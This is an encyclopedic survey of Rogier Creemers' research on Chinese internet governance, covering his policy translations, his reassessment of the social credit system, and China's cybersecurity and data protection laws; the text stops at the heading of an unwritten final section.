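# Rogier Creemers' research on Chinese digital and AI governance

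## Early work on Party ideology, media control and translation, 2009–2017

Rogier Creemers is a scholar of Chinese law and governance at Leiden University. He studies how the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) and the Chinese state regulate digital technology and use it to govern. He trained in Chinese studies and international relations, and completed a doctorate in law at Maastricht University in 2012 with a dissertation on audiovisual piracy in China. He then worked at Oxford before moving to Leiden, where he is an assistant professor, according to the university's profile, *Rogier Creemers*. He also co-founded DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. It began at New America, a Washington think tank, where Creemers was publishing under its name by July 2017, and is now based at Stanford University. From 2019 to 2023 he directed a project on China and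 global cybersecurity for the Leiden Asia Centre, funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, according to the centre's *Rogier Creemers*.

Creemers' first listed article, from 2009, dealt with how a World Trade Organization case affected piracy in China. The country's Copyright Law denied protection to works that the authorities had not approved, until the WTO challenge succeeded, as he recounted in *Party ideology and Chinese law* (2020). Explaining the trade in pirated films meant reading the censorship rules, which came from Party and state bodies whose documents few people outside China read.

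### How Chinese policy documents fit together

Policy in China starts with the Party, and statutes come lower in the hierarchy. Creemers and Trevaskes (2020), in *Ideology and organisation in Chinese law*, describe "a nested hierarchy of documents" that leads back to the Party's constitution and the reports of its five-yearly congresses. Each level adds detail, from the central leadership down to the ministries and then the localities.

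| Type of document | Who issues it | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision or communiqué | The Party's Central Committee | 2014 decision on the rule of law | Party members and officials, through Party discipline |
| Planning document | The Central Committee or the State Council, China's government cabinet | 2015 "Internet Plus" opinions | Agencies and local governments, which receive tasks; firms and citizens only indirectly |
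| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Tort Law | Everyone, often in general terms |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council | Internet Information Service Management Rules | Firms and individuals |
| Agency measures or provisions | Ministries and regulators | 2014 rules on instant messaging | Firms and users in the agency's field |
| Judicial interpretation | The Supreme People's Court | 2013 interpretation on online defamation | Lower courts |

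The rules in the lower rows matter more than a foreign lawyer might expect, because many laws contain little detail and leave the substance to agencies. Courts, in principle, have no jurisdiction over regulations from the ministries or the State Council. The legislature's Standing Committee can rescind them, but Creemers noted in 2020 that it had never done so.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, is both a Party body and a state body. Creemers (2015), in *The Pivot in Chinese Cybergovernance*, traced its origin to a small office for online content that the government set up in 2011, initially without its own staff. In February 2014, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired the first meeting of a new Party committee on cybersecurity and "informatisation" (the spread of information technology through government and the economy). The content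 office became the committee's secretariat and took the English name CAC. That August, the State Council put it in charge of all online content.

Observers disagreed early on about the new body's purpose. In *Drastically intensified internet censorship. New type of propaganda. IT-backed authoritarianism* (2016), the Berlin think tank MERICS judged that it concentrated on controlling information rather than on stopping hackers and cyber criminals. Creemers described a wider remit that also included infrastructure, cybercrime and diplomacy, though his account also began with the body's origins in the propaganda apparatus.

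### The China Copyright and Media blog

On his blog, China Copyright and Media, Creemers translated the plans, notices and agency rules that set out most Chinese internet policy. Official English versions exist for some national statutes but rarely for these documents, and the Party never meant to publish some of the most revealing texts. The blog included Central Committee decisions, ministry notices on online video, court interpretations, speeches by the CAC's first director Lu Wei, polemics from Party journals and the house rules of the microblog platform Sina Weibo. It also included the State Council's 2014 plan for a social credit system and "Document No. 9", a secret communiqué of April 2013 in which the Central Committee listed seven ideological dangers.

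Creemers used the blog as the evidence base for his own scholarship. In *Cyber China* (2016), an article on propaganda and surveillance that appeared in print in 2017, 26 of the 105 footnotes cite translations on the blog. Readers who don't know Chinese can therefore check his argument against the translated documents. But because Creemers often both translated and interpreted the documents, a translation error can carry over into his analysis.

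DigiChina later took over the material and tags it as imported from the blog. It states in a notice that it has not edited or double-checked these translations, or standardised them with its own. The caution is justified, since there are errors in DigiChina's copy of the *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020). The English gives the target year as 2013 instead of 2035, and refers to everyone's "quality" before the law instead of equality. It also omits a clause on social credit about encouraging people and firms with bad records to correct their violations voluntarily. The Chinese original is printed underneath. The first two errors are obvious, but the omission, which removes one of the milder parts of the passage, is not.

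### Reading a document from the top

Creemers practised a way of reading Chinese policy and legal texts for years before he described it. *Party ideology and Chinese law* gives the fullest description, starting with how officials structure a policy document. The document opens with the present situation and the policy already in force. Next comes the "guiding ideology", a list of slogans and principles that hurried readers skip, followed by objectives and priorities, and finally organisational measures. Legal texts nearly always name the higher policy they carry out. Creemers therefore looks first at who issued a text, then at the political problem it names, the Party vocabulary it uses, and the tasks it assigns and to whom, and only then at what it legally requires.

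In *The Pivot*, Creemers noted that the State Council issued the "Internet Plus" agenda for digital growth and the plans that followed it, and that these documents hardly mentioned the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). He took this as a sign that the regulator had lost standing once it had largely finished remaking the rules on content.

In Document No. 9, the Party described the internet as a channel through which "mistaken" thinking entered public debate. Within months, Lu Wei had set seven "baselines" for online celebrities, and the police had arrested one of the best known.

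Outsiders most easily misread Chinese politics through its vocabulary. In 2013, reform-minded writers tried to win official acceptance for the term "constitutional governance" (*xianzheng*), but they failed, and the Party adopted "governing the country according to the Constitution" (*yixian zhiguo*) instead. The two phrases look interchangeable in English, but Creemers explains that in Chinese politics, using the first marks a speaker as a dissenter, while using the second marks them as loyal.

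The tasks set in Chinese planning documents give advance notice of rules. The rule-of-law outline of December 2020, for example, imposes nothing on companies, but one paragraph instructs the authorities to write management rules for "algorithmic recommendations" and deepfakes, and to draft a personal information protection law. That law followed in 2021, and China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, almost fifteen months after the outline.

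A judicial interpretation of September 2013 made certain false posts punishable by up to three years in prison if other users forwarded them 500 times or viewed them 5,000 times. Creemers read this defamation rule alongside the campaign against "Big Vs", verified Weibo users with very large followings, as a deterrent to building a large audience at all. Users did move from Weibo to WeChat, a more private messaging service where news travels more slowly and which the police can reportedly still monitor.

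### The internet under Xi, in three studies

*The Pivot* covers the first two years of Xi's leadership and attributes three aims to it: ending the previous leadership's ambivalence about open debate online, centralising control over a field that many agencies had fought over, and preparing to use information technology throughout government. Creemers concluded that few of the measures were new, but that the leadership now considered them more important. Besides official texts and press reports, he used interviews in Beijing, which supply some of the best material. For example, a policymaker told him that a promised national cyber strategy had stalled partly because officials could not agree whether it should serve commerce or security first, a dispute unlikely to appear in a published plan. Creemers was therefore cautious about how far control had been centralised, since the CAC and the foreign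 ministry were still sending separate delegations to the same conference in The Hague.

In *Cyber China*, Creemers examines what the control was for. He borrows the idea of "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that a state can govern only what it can read, so it simplifies and registers what it governs. Real-name registration ties online activity to a known person, and a market with a few giant companies is easier to supervise than one with thousands of small ones. The authorities want to see what citizens do but try to limit what citizens can see of one another, which is why WeChat suits them better than Weibo. Creemers calls the result a "Panspectron", a term from the writer Manuel DeLanda. Whereas a Panopticon has one watcher in the middle, a Panspectron has sensors everywhere, collects data about everybody, and uses computers to pick out what matters later.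 The article documents the registration rules closely, but the Panspectron is more of a projection, and Creemers concedes that the new system was still in its infancy.

Creemers (2017), in *Cyber-Leninism*, goes much further back in history to explain how China has changed the internet. He argues that most researchers had instead asked how the internet would change China, and had treated the government as a black box. He draws on imperial Confucianism and on Leninism, Lenin's doctrine of rule by a disciplined vanguard party. Both hold that the right to rule belongs to those who have mastered the correct doctrine, and both assume that all legitimate interests can eventually be harmonised, so disagreement looks like error or disobedience. Creemers finds a recurring cycle, from the Party's wartime base at Yan'an through 1957 and 1979 to 1989, in which leaders allow criticism, intellectuals respond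 and a crackdown follows. The rise and fall of Weibo fits this cycle "in slow motion". The chapter relies mainly on historians and cites only a few policy documents. It is the most readable of the three works and the hardest to test, since such a broad pattern can fit many different events. Creemers also warns against treating China as unique.

The 2020 book *Law and the Party in China*, which Creemers edited with Susan Trevaskes, a scholar of Chinese justice, turned this approach into a programme for legal research. In it, they call for the study of the legal system "from an internal perspective". For example, Creemers reads Xi's remark that power belongs in a cage of rules as a demand for discipline, with rules that bind the officials who act for the state but leave the state itself free. Many foreign readers would take the same remark as a promise to protect citizens from the state. On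 Creemers' reading, even a citizen's lawsuit against a local office is partly a way for Beijing to monitor its subordinates.

### Myth and operational reality

The book builds on a 1960s school that explained Communist China through its ideology and organisation. In 1982 the political scientist Chalmers Johnson accused that school of "mistaking myth for operational reality", which is still the most serious objection to the book's approach. Creemers and Trevaskes accept the charge where the aim is to describe how people actually behave. They reply that they are instead asking what the leadership intends by its legal reforms, and that in China the myth shapes the institutions through which everybody has to work. This is a good defence of the approach as a way to explain why a rule exists, but the approach doesn't show whether companies obey the rule.

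Vivienne Shue and Patricia Thornton, two scholars of Chinese politics, make the related criticism that talk of a Party "playbook" credits the leadership with more order than it has. They prefer the image of a fairground, with many acts running at once and little coordination. Creemers and Trevaskes report this in a footnote and grant in their main text that the myth is "somewhat of a patchwork". One of their own contributors, Seppänen (2020), in *Disorientation for the New Era*, finds confusion among both Party ideologues and foreign scholars about how rules relate to "the political". If the people who write the doctrine are confused about it, a tidy reconstruction probably makes it look more coherent than it is.

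Party ideology can shape policy even when officials do not believe in it. Creemers points out that a judge can apply a rule without admiring it, and that a cynical official who performs the role still produces the policy. He also says that nobody can deduce the content of a particular legal rule from ideological first principles, a limit that users of his translations sometimes forget.

Creemers' own articles contain good evidence of the gap between official texts and practice. Rules requiring bloggers to register under their real names dated from the mid-2000s, but companies largely ignored them for years. The State Council announced trial measures to merge the telephone, cable and internet networks in 2010, but five years later the merger had mostly not happened. The planning documents are also uneven as forecasts. The paragraph of the 2020 outline that foreshadowed the algorithm rules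 also calls for revising the general rules on internet information services. The State Council had published a draft revision of those rules in 2012, but it never took effect. The outline doesn't indicate which of the two tasks would move quickly.

The weakness is clearest where Creemers moved from describing a plan to predicting its likely effects. *The Pivot* acknowledged that it had little evidence about the results of the Weibo crackdown beyond glowing reports in the Party press. He was bolder on social credit. *The Pivot* described a system that would use big data to measure citizens' trustworthiness, and *Cyber China* called it "not unlikely" that bad behaviour online would affect a person's livelihood, insurance or children's schooling. Both forecasts rested largely on the wording of the 2014 plan, and by 2018 he was reassessing it.

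## Social credit: the 2014 translation, the Western alarm and the 2018 reassessment

The plan behind those forecasts was the State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), which Creemers translated for his blog. As a planning document, it penalised nobody directly. The State Council began by listing problems that persisted "in spite of repeated bans", including food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct. It concluded that dishonesty was punished too lightly and that official records of it had many gaps. Its proposed remedy covered four fields.

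| Field | Whose conduct | Examples of what the State Council asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Officials and local governments | Honesty files on civil servants; checks on whether local governments keep their promises |
| Commerce | Firms and some of their staff | Blacklists for tax offences; temporary bans on bad suppliers in public procurement |
| Society | Hospitals, schools, employers, charities and individuals | Blacklists for people who cheat to get social housing; credit files on internet users |
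| Justice | Courts, prosecutors, police and lawyers | Better enforcement of judgments; publication of police procedures |

The State Council's goals for 2020 were basic laws and standards for credit, records covering the whole of society, a market in credit services, and a fully working system of rewards and punishments. Each ministry would build a database for its own field, and each locality would merge its departments' records. Each person and organisation would have a single code so that officials could match entries from different databases. Agencies in every sector would keep blacklists, and other agencies would add their own penalties, so that people who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step". Those with good records would get simpler procedures. The State Council also asked for complaint channels, privacy protection and some leniency for people who had put right minor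 breaches.

None of this requires a score. The State Council came closest to one in a passage on the internet, where it told officials to evaluate "the online behaviour of netizens" and "record their credit rank", and to blacklist people for online fraud and rumour-mongering. Creemers' translation of a second passage contains a small slip on the point that foreign readers later misunderstood. It calls for a "credit ranking" of lawyers, teachers, journalists, vets and other professionals, but in the Chinese text printed underneath, the State Council asks only for credit records on these people.

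### Credit, sincerity and trust

*Xinyong*, the "credit" in social credit, is the ordinary word for financial credit, but it also covers a person's reliability in keeping promises. *Chengxin*, which Creemers usually translates as "sincerity", means honesty or integrity. Both words contain the character *xin*, trust, so a Chinese official can discuss finance and morality in the same sentence without seeming to change the subject. The State Council did this in the opening lines of its document, which aimed to raise society's *chengxin* awareness and *xinyong* levels. In Creemers' translation, "the honest mentality and credit levels of the entire society", these read like two unrelated aims. English readers associate "credit" with banks and "sincerity" with feelings, so neither word quite fits misconduct such as a factory selling unsafe food.

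The English translation also obscures where the plan came from. To show its authority, the State Council quoted four earlier Party and state sources, three of which named a system to be built: a social *zhengxin* system (*zhengxin* is the term for credit reporting of the kind lenders consult), a social *chengxin* system and a social *xinyong* system. Creemers translated all three as "social credit system". As a result, the State Council seems to be repeating the name of one established project, when the Chinese text ties together projects with different names and partly different purposes.

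ChinaFile's *Unprecedented Reach of China's Surveillance State* makes the fair objection that the State Council never defined "trust", though it wanted to correct such things as "benefiting oneself at others' expense". No translation could have fixed this vagueness, which left local officials to decide what counted as trust.

### How the score took hold

In April 2015 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported on the translation and interviewed Creemers. The article opened by claiming that China was giving each of its 1.3 billion citizens "a score for his or her behavior", in the English text quoted in *China announces it is scoring its citizens using big data* (2015), a post on the forum MetaFilter. The newspaper also said that every adult would have a "credit code" from 2020, and that a bad one could lose somebody a job or a home. The State Council had asked for codes, but as identifiers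 similar to tax numbers, which can't be good or bad.

Creemers was partly responsible for the mistake. He told the newspaper, in passages quoted in Techdirt's *The Great Database of China*, that a job might require "a certain score", and he imagined citizens rating their doctors and professors. Other China scholars were also alarmed. In July 2015, Johan Lagerkvist warned in PEN/Opp's *Wrong values, no money* that the authorities would link people's purchases, statements and comments to their identity cards.

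The best-known American version had a different origin. *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (Stanley, 2015), written for the American Civil Liberties Union in October 2015, described a score between 350 and 950 that would become compulsory by 2020. Political posts, buying video games or having friends who broke the rules would lower it. Three days later, Stanley added a note saying that others were questioning his source and that he wished he had been more explicit about his own doubts.

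The range of 350 to 950 comes from Sesame Credit, a product of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant and one of eight company pilots the central bank allowed in 2015. In *Social Credit And Digital Governance*, a report for the research firm Gavekal, Creemers (2020) explained that Sesame, which was part credit rating and part loyalty scheme, used machine learning to rate people on their identity information, record on the platform, spending, use of Ant's payment system outside the platform, and number of highly rated friends. High scorers got perks such as hotel rooms without a deposit, and low scorers faced no explicit punishment. The central bank gave none of the eight companies a permanent licence, because each wanted to keep its data to help its own lending business.

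Reporters had some reason to connect Sesame's scores with the state system. In November 2015 the Los Angeles Times' *China prepares to rank its citizens on ‘social credit’* described a promotion that let Sesame's top scorers use an express security lane at Beijing's main airport, and reported that the authorities envisaged bringing company scores into the state system. A Sesame executive had said that someone who bought nappies would look more trustworthy than someone who played computer games all day. The company later denied that purchases affected scores in this way.

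In the same Los Angeles Times article, Creemers said that much of the data collection was there "to overcome horrible problems of bad government", but he acknowledged that the state would have many opportunities to abuse it. He was more sceptical in August 2016, when he pointed out in ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing’s Capacity for Control?* that Shanghai's catalogue of credit information already ran to more than 1,200 items, about 1,000 of them on businesses, and that every wrong entry would make the system less useful. Officials would also have to agree how much each kind of behaviour should count, which they had never managed to do when evaluating their own cadres. He wondered whether the project was an attempt at mind control or "a somewhat more banal Weberian expansion of the bureaucracy", a reference to Max Weber's account of administration by rules and files. Mirjam Meissner,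 another contributor, expected the large internet companies to hand over their data for one national scoring system.

That October, Denyer (2016) asked readers of the Washington Post article *Social credit system relies on big data* to imagine a single score that decided whether they could borrow money, travel or get a date. Creemers told him that scoring 1.3 billion people "would be a huge challenge", both technically and politically. He questioned whether the Party could build such a system but did not yet dispute that it wanted to.

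His academic work from the same period was less dismissive than his later summaries might suggest. *Disrupting the Chinese State* (Creemers, 2017), first presented in May 2016, argued that the Party-state and the big private internet companies were growing into a "strategic public-private nexus". It said new data could help Beijing see what local officials had always relied on distance to hide, but that old problems, such as agencies not sharing information, would probably reappear online. By 2017 he was describing what already existed, and in an interview with Digital Asia Hub (2017) he called the court blacklist "a binary system" that involved no measurement.

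### The 2018 paper

Creemers set out the reassessment in full in *China's Social Credit System* (May 2018). He called social credit "a relatively crude tool" and described it as an "ecosystem of initiatives" based on the shared idea that people and firms behave better when their conduct has consequences. Central ministries, local governments and companies had each applied this idea in their own way, and nobody had combined the results into a single system.

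The central government's main instrument was the blacklist. There were over a dozen central lists at the time, according to DigiChina's summary of the paper, *China’s ‘Social Credit System’ Isn’t What It Sometimes Seems*. The broadest listed people who had failed to carry out a court judgment, without giving them a score. More than 40 government departments and other organisations helped to enforce it. A person who ignored an order to repay a debt could lose access to flights, luxury purchases, some jobs and loans. These penalties were added to the original one and were deliberately disproportionate, because Chinese courts had struggled to enforce their judgments.

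Creemers found no artificial intelligence in these decisions and very little automation. The one automated function he could document flagged anyone whom departments had reported three or more times for misconduct too minor for a blacklist. Some local trials, such as the one in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, ranked people, and some collected information with facial recognition cameras. Most of the data came from digitised government records.

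He also argued that the system was "not primarily 'political'". The lead agencies were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles economic planning, and the central bank, with the police and propaganda authorities in supporting roles. He wrote that the government already had "much more targeted and scary tools" against separatism or subversion. His account of which agencies ran social credit and what they mostly used it for is persuasive. It is less reassuring, because Creemers himself included the Party's "view of civic virtue in everyday life" among the things the system was meant to promote, and rewarding a government's own idea of virtue is political even if dissidents are left to the police.

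The 2020 Gavekal report describes some of the local schemes. Rongcheng started each resident on 1,000 points and listed 150 ways to gain credit and 570 to lose it. Residents lost 10 points for abusing a dog and 100 for burying someone in too large a grave. Officials in Zhejiang province planned to punish people for changing jobs too often, which is legal. Creemers maintained in the same report that social credit could not create new offences. That holds for the national blacklists he described, but the Zhejiang officials were trying to create one.

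From 2015 onwards, Creemers saw the social credit system mainly as a remedy for weak enforcement and bad administration, but his view of how it worked changed a good deal. In 2015 he expected it to involve scores and citizens rating one another, and in August 2016 he still expected the state to add data from private platforms. By 2020 he was writing that the national system gave individuals no scores, used no commercial data and did not have citizens rate one another. His view changed partly because he could by then look at what officials had built, whereas earlier he had mostly had their plans. But the 2018 paper corrected his own earlier expectations as well as journalists' errors.

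### The case for worrying anyway

Social credit can be criticised even if it doesn't give each person a single score. Cheung and Chen, in *From Datafication to Data State*, define a "data state" as one that can monitor, evaluate and control its subjects through data, "leaving them little room to defend their autonomy". They object that the system judges people on records stripped of context and imposes disproportionate, partly automated punishments. Much of this is compatible with the views of Creemers, who also called the punishments disproportionate. Groot, in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that some 23 million people had faced blacklist restrictions by late 2019. Creemers reported frequent complaints that people learned late that they had been blacklisted and had no way to appeal.

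Creemers disagrees with Cheung and Chen mainly about where the system is heading. Cheung and Chen's larger warning holds only if the state fully integrates social credit and connects it to its other data programmes. Creemers accepted in 2020 that centralisation and the growth of surveillance during the Covid-19 epidemic had increased the capacity for intrusive control. But he thought the risk of AI-driven repression was low, because the Party would not let an algorithm take decisions away from its officials. That inference seems hasty, because an official can keep the final say and still approve whatever the software flags. The Covid health codes, which he discussed in the same report, already used an algorithm to sort people into green, yellow and red.

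### What later research found

The most useful later evidence is Knight's Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), which includes a detailed case study of Jiangsu province. Creemers was one of the supervisors (Leiden University's notice of the defence, *Trust is Good, Control is Better*, 2025), so the dissertation isn't a fully independent check. The same caution applies to *Automating Governance in China?*, a 2025 book on the subject that Creemers co-edited.

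Knight shows that much of the 2014 outline came from local governments. Jiangsu began work on social credit in 2004, and the State Council later repeated much of the language and structure of the province's early documents. One of its counties, Suining, ran the scheme that foreign reporters most often cited as a warning. In 2010, officials there gave each resident 1,000 points, defined 29 acts that would raise or lower the total, and graded people from A to D. In March they printed residents' names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. *Southern Metropolis Daily*, known for its investigative reporting, attacked the scheme. Journalists and academics elsewhere in China took up the story, and some critics compared the scores to the "good citizen" certificates of the Japanese occupation. Knight found that officials kept the scheme, removed the deductions for a handful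 of activities and hid the details of the changes from the press, although English-language accounts often say the county closed it down.

This supports Creemers' argument about fragmentation but makes the local scores look less like a temporary embarrassment. Jiangsu's figures also complicate the common claim that social credit is mostly about companies. Creemers reported that about 80% of the categories in the national catalogue concerned businesses. In Jiangsu, about 81% of the 6.9 billion pieces of information collected by the end of 2020 concerned individuals. The figures are compatible because the first counts types of information and the second counts entries, and both are relevant to whom the system watches.

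Knight's evidence on resources suggests the opposite. From 2009 to 2013 the province budgeted 10 million yuan a year for the system, about 0.002% of provincial spending in 2010. The committee in charge had planned to meet every six months but met three times between 2015 and 2020. In the short propositions published with the dissertation, Knight wrote that Western coverage was "far more 'Black Mirror' than the system itself", but also that "Big Brother doesn't just watch—he ranks".

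MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* also supports the main findings of the 2018 paper. The institute had been among the more alarmed observers in 2016, but it now called social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes and found that the state still excluded private technology companies from building it. It also saw an acute risk that "credit" would become an arbitrary term with disproportionate punishments attached.

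Lawmaking has been slower than Creemers predicted. He expected a public draft of a national Social Credit Law by early 2021, but the NDRC did not publish one for comment until November 2022. MERICS had thought that standard national rules might take years. In July 2020 the NDRC had already published rules that limited blacklists to serious violations, required officials to notify people before listing them, and barred local governments from using data outside the national catalogue. Seven provinces had their own social credit regulations by the end of 2020, and Jiangsu's took effect in January 2022.

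### Who listened

Creemers' translation shaped how English readers learned about the plan. The Los Angeles Times quoted the State Council in his exact words, including "only if there is mutual sincere treatment between members of society". It interviewed him as a scholar but did not mention that the translation was his. Denyer also used Creemers' phrase "keeping trust is glorious". The translation therefore reached a mass audience, but most of those readers saw it quoted in a story about scores.

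The correction was widely read too. By July 2026 people had downloaded the 2018 paper 34,779 times from the repository SSRN, compared with 440 times for *Disrupting the Chinese State*. These counts don't show whether the paper changed anyone's mind. Others contributed to the correction, and Creemers credited conversations with Shazeda Ahmed, Samantha Hoffman, Jeremy Daum and Flora Sapio, who were studying the same subject.

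Politicians kept repeating the earlier account. In February 2020, almost two years after the paper, Samantha Power, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, told an audience at Harvard that China was using artificial intelligence to score every citizen on their movements, purchases, religion and the records of their family and friends. Creemers opened his Gavekal report with her speech and called this account "largely wrong, both in concept and in detail".

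The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring. The Act does not mention China, and the shared subject doesn't show that the ban came from the same belief. The ban would also not cover the court blacklist, the part of the Chinese system with the broadest consequences. It applies only to AI systems, and on Creemers' account the blacklist uses no AI.

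## Cybersecurity law, data protection and the campaign against internet platforms, 2017–2023

China still had no national social credit statute in 2022, but it had legislated much faster on networks and data. Between 2016 and 2021, its legislature passed three laws that *Data Protection in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, calls the main pillars of the country's rules on personal information.

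| Law | In force | Purpose | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017 | Secure networks; protect "cyberspace sovereignty", national security and users' rights | Protect networks; check users' identities; help the police; keep certain data in China | The CAC coordinates; the telecoms ministry, the police and others act in their own fields |
| Data Security Law | September 2021 | Stop the misuse of any kind of data from harming national security or the public interest | Classify data; protect "important" and "national core" data more strictly | Ministries draw up the data categories for their own sectors |
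| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Protect people from misuse of their data | Have a lawful ground, such as consent, for using data; large platforms must also set up an oversight body made up mainly of outsiders | The CAC coordinates; other central and local regulators share the work |

According to the credit line on DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China (First Draft)* (2015), Creemers contributed the first two chapters, among others, to a joint translation led by Jeremy Daum of the website China Law Translate. With Paul Triolo, Samm Sacks and Graham Webster, he later wrote *China’s Cybersecurity Law One Year On*, which described the rules for foreign companies as still evolving six months after the law took effect. Leiden University lists him as a co-author of DigiChina's commentaries on the draft and final versions of the Personal Information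 Protection Law.

### What "cybersecurity" covers

The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. According to DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), they must keep network logs for at least six months, refuse messaging and similar services to people who won't give their real identity, and provide "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security. Creemers described this last duty as open-ended in *Is China's Cybersecurity Law Visionary?* (2017). Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and finance, must also store personal information and "important data" on the mainland. If they buy equipment that might affect national security, the authorities review the purchase first.

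The law defines cybersecurity in terms a Western engineer would recognize, as preventing attacks and accidents and keeping data complete, confidential and usable. But it also promotes "core socialist values" and bans a long list of online content, including incitement to separatism and false information that disrupts the economy. DigiChina's English translation of one banned item is misleading. It refers to inciting "subversion of national sovereignty", but the Chinese term, *guojia zhengquan*, means state power. The word for sovereignty is *zhuquan*, which appears in Article 1.

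Creemers published two articles on this broad idea of security in 2023. *The Chinese conception of cybersecurity* traced how successive leaderships had identified digital dangers and what institutions and rules they had devised in response. In *Cybersecurity law and regulation in China*, which grew out of his working paper *China's Cybersecurity Regime* (2022), he reported that security rules went back to China's first internet connections in the 1990s but remained fragmented, partly because the authorities lacked technical skill. Centralisation began in 2014 with a strategy to make China a "cyber power". By 2016, the government was treating censorship, data protection, critical infrastructure, product certification and the reporting of software flaws as parts of one problem.

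He connected this to what he calls the smart state, in which the Chinese government uses data and automation to administer more effectively. A government that relies on data has more to lose when somebody steals or corrupts that data. In the 2021 Nordic Asia Podcast interview *China's New Data Security Law and Cyber Sovereignty*, Creemers said that Chinese leaders had worried about the risks of digitalisation while Western governments were still optimistic about technology. His working paper describes implementation as uneven, however, because agencies quarrelled and officials had to add security to systems that were already running.

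The legislature has since amended the law, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under a new Article 3, cybersecurity work "upholds the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The general provisions of the original law did not mention the Party. Creemers recommends reading the Party documents that rank above the law, and anyone who had done so would already have assumed the Party's leadership.

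### Cyber sovereignty in theory and practice

Cyber sovereignty is the claim that each state may govern the internet within its territory as it sees fit. Chinese diplomats have used the term prominently since a government White Paper of 2010. Creemers (2020), in *China’s conception of cyber sovereignty*, complained that scholars had mostly studied its role in diplomacy and taken its content for granted. He found three principles in the official texts:

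- Governments have sovereign rights against one another, so no state can invoke a universal right to free expression against another's censorship.
- Governments stand above companies and other private bodies, which may advise on internet governance but should not have the final say.
- States are equal, and none should dominate the internet as China believes the United States does.

Creemers traced the distrust behind these principles to the end of the First World War. China, appealing to self-determination, asked for the return of the German concessions in Shandong, but the Allies gave them to Japan. Western support for the Tiananmen protests of 1989 convinced the Party leadership that foreign powers wanted to bring it down. He concluded that sovereignty in Chinese usage is mainly about the integrity of the political system. Western governments therefore tend to hear appeals to sovereignty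 as a defence of the abuses that human rights law is meant to restrain.

The more useful half of the chapter covers what China did at home to put the claim into practice. Creemers grouped the measures into three strategies. "Territorialization" means keeping actors and data inside the country, as the storage rule in the Cybersecurity Law does. "Indigenization" means replacing foreign technology. A Party journal claimed in 2014 that foreign products still accounted for 82% of China's servers and 95.6% of its operating systems. The third strategy was state investment in research, training and industry. The first two worked well for controlling content, since the Great Firewall blocked foreign sites and licensing rules kept foreign companies out. Replacing foreign operating systems and semiconductors was much harder, and Chinese products still lagged far behind when he wrote. Some state venture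 funds disappointed, and subsidies damaged relations with trading partners.

China was also more flexible in practice than in its rhetoric. From 2001 to 2009 it boycotted the conferences of ICANN, the American non-profit that manages internet domain names, partly because Taiwan took part as an equal. It returned after ICANN agreed to call Taiwan "Chinese Taipei" and gave a Chinese body control of the top-level domains in Chinese characters. It also kept proposing that the United Nations take over ICANN's functions.

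Creemers' project at the Leiden Asia Centre examined China's influence on global diplomatic and technical rule-making. Its 2021 reports included one on China's role in digital standards and the impact on the Netherlands and Europe, one on Russian views of China in cyberspace, one on China's cyber institutions, and one on how affected countries saw the Digital Silk Road, Beijing's programme to support Chinese technology companies abroad. The sovereignty chapter had found that other countries' adoption of Chinese standards remained "extremely limited".

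### Protecting people from companies, and the state from everyone

The Cybersecurity Law left most of the detail on data protection to the regulators. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China*, they drafted several general regulations after 2016 but adopted none, partly because the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security were fighting over the budgets and prestige that would come with the job. In 2018 the matter went back to the legislature, under closer control by the central leadership.

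The result was two laws with different aims. In the 2021 interview, Creemers argued that they had to be read together. He was writing about them at the time, and his article *China's emerging data protection framework* appeared the following year. The Personal Information Protection Law protects individuals, mainly from companies. Public anger over fraud contributed to it, especially after 18-year-old Xu Yuyu lost her college savings to a telephone swindler and died of a heart attack in 2016. The Data Security Law protects the state and the public interest, and it covers all data, from personal records to readings from dams and power grids. Creemers knew of no comparable law in the United States or Europe.

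The Personal Information Protection Law borrows heavily from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *China’s New Comprehensive Data Protection Law*, China's legislators followed the GDPR's model for the lawful grounds for using personal data but left out "legitimate interest". Under the GDPR, this ground lets a company use personal data without consent if it has an interest, such as preventing fraud, that the person's own interests do not outweigh. On paper, Chinese companies therefore have less freedom than European ones to use personal data.

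The law also applies to government bodies but gives them much more freedom. The China Project's *China's data legislation matures* (2022) notes that they can obtain personal data whenever this falls within their statutory duties. Chinese law has no meaningful equivalent to the fundamental right to privacy that Europeans can invoke. Angela Zhang (2021), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that the law created no independent data protection agency and left enforcement to a patchwork of thinly staffed regulators.

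Government bodies must also follow rules on cybersecurity and data, but those rules are mostly enforced by the bodies above them. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, forbids regulators to use the information they collect for anything but cybersecurity. Under the original text, a company that mishandled personal data could be fined up to ten times its unlawful gains, but when a government office neglects its network security, the office above it orders a correction and disciplines the people responsible. This fits Creemers' reading of Xi's "cage of rules" as discipline for officials.

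The China Project expected the detailed rules to take years, and they did. The CAC published a draft regulation on network data in November 2021. The State Council issued the final version in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China’s Network Data Security Regime*.

### The rectification of the platforms

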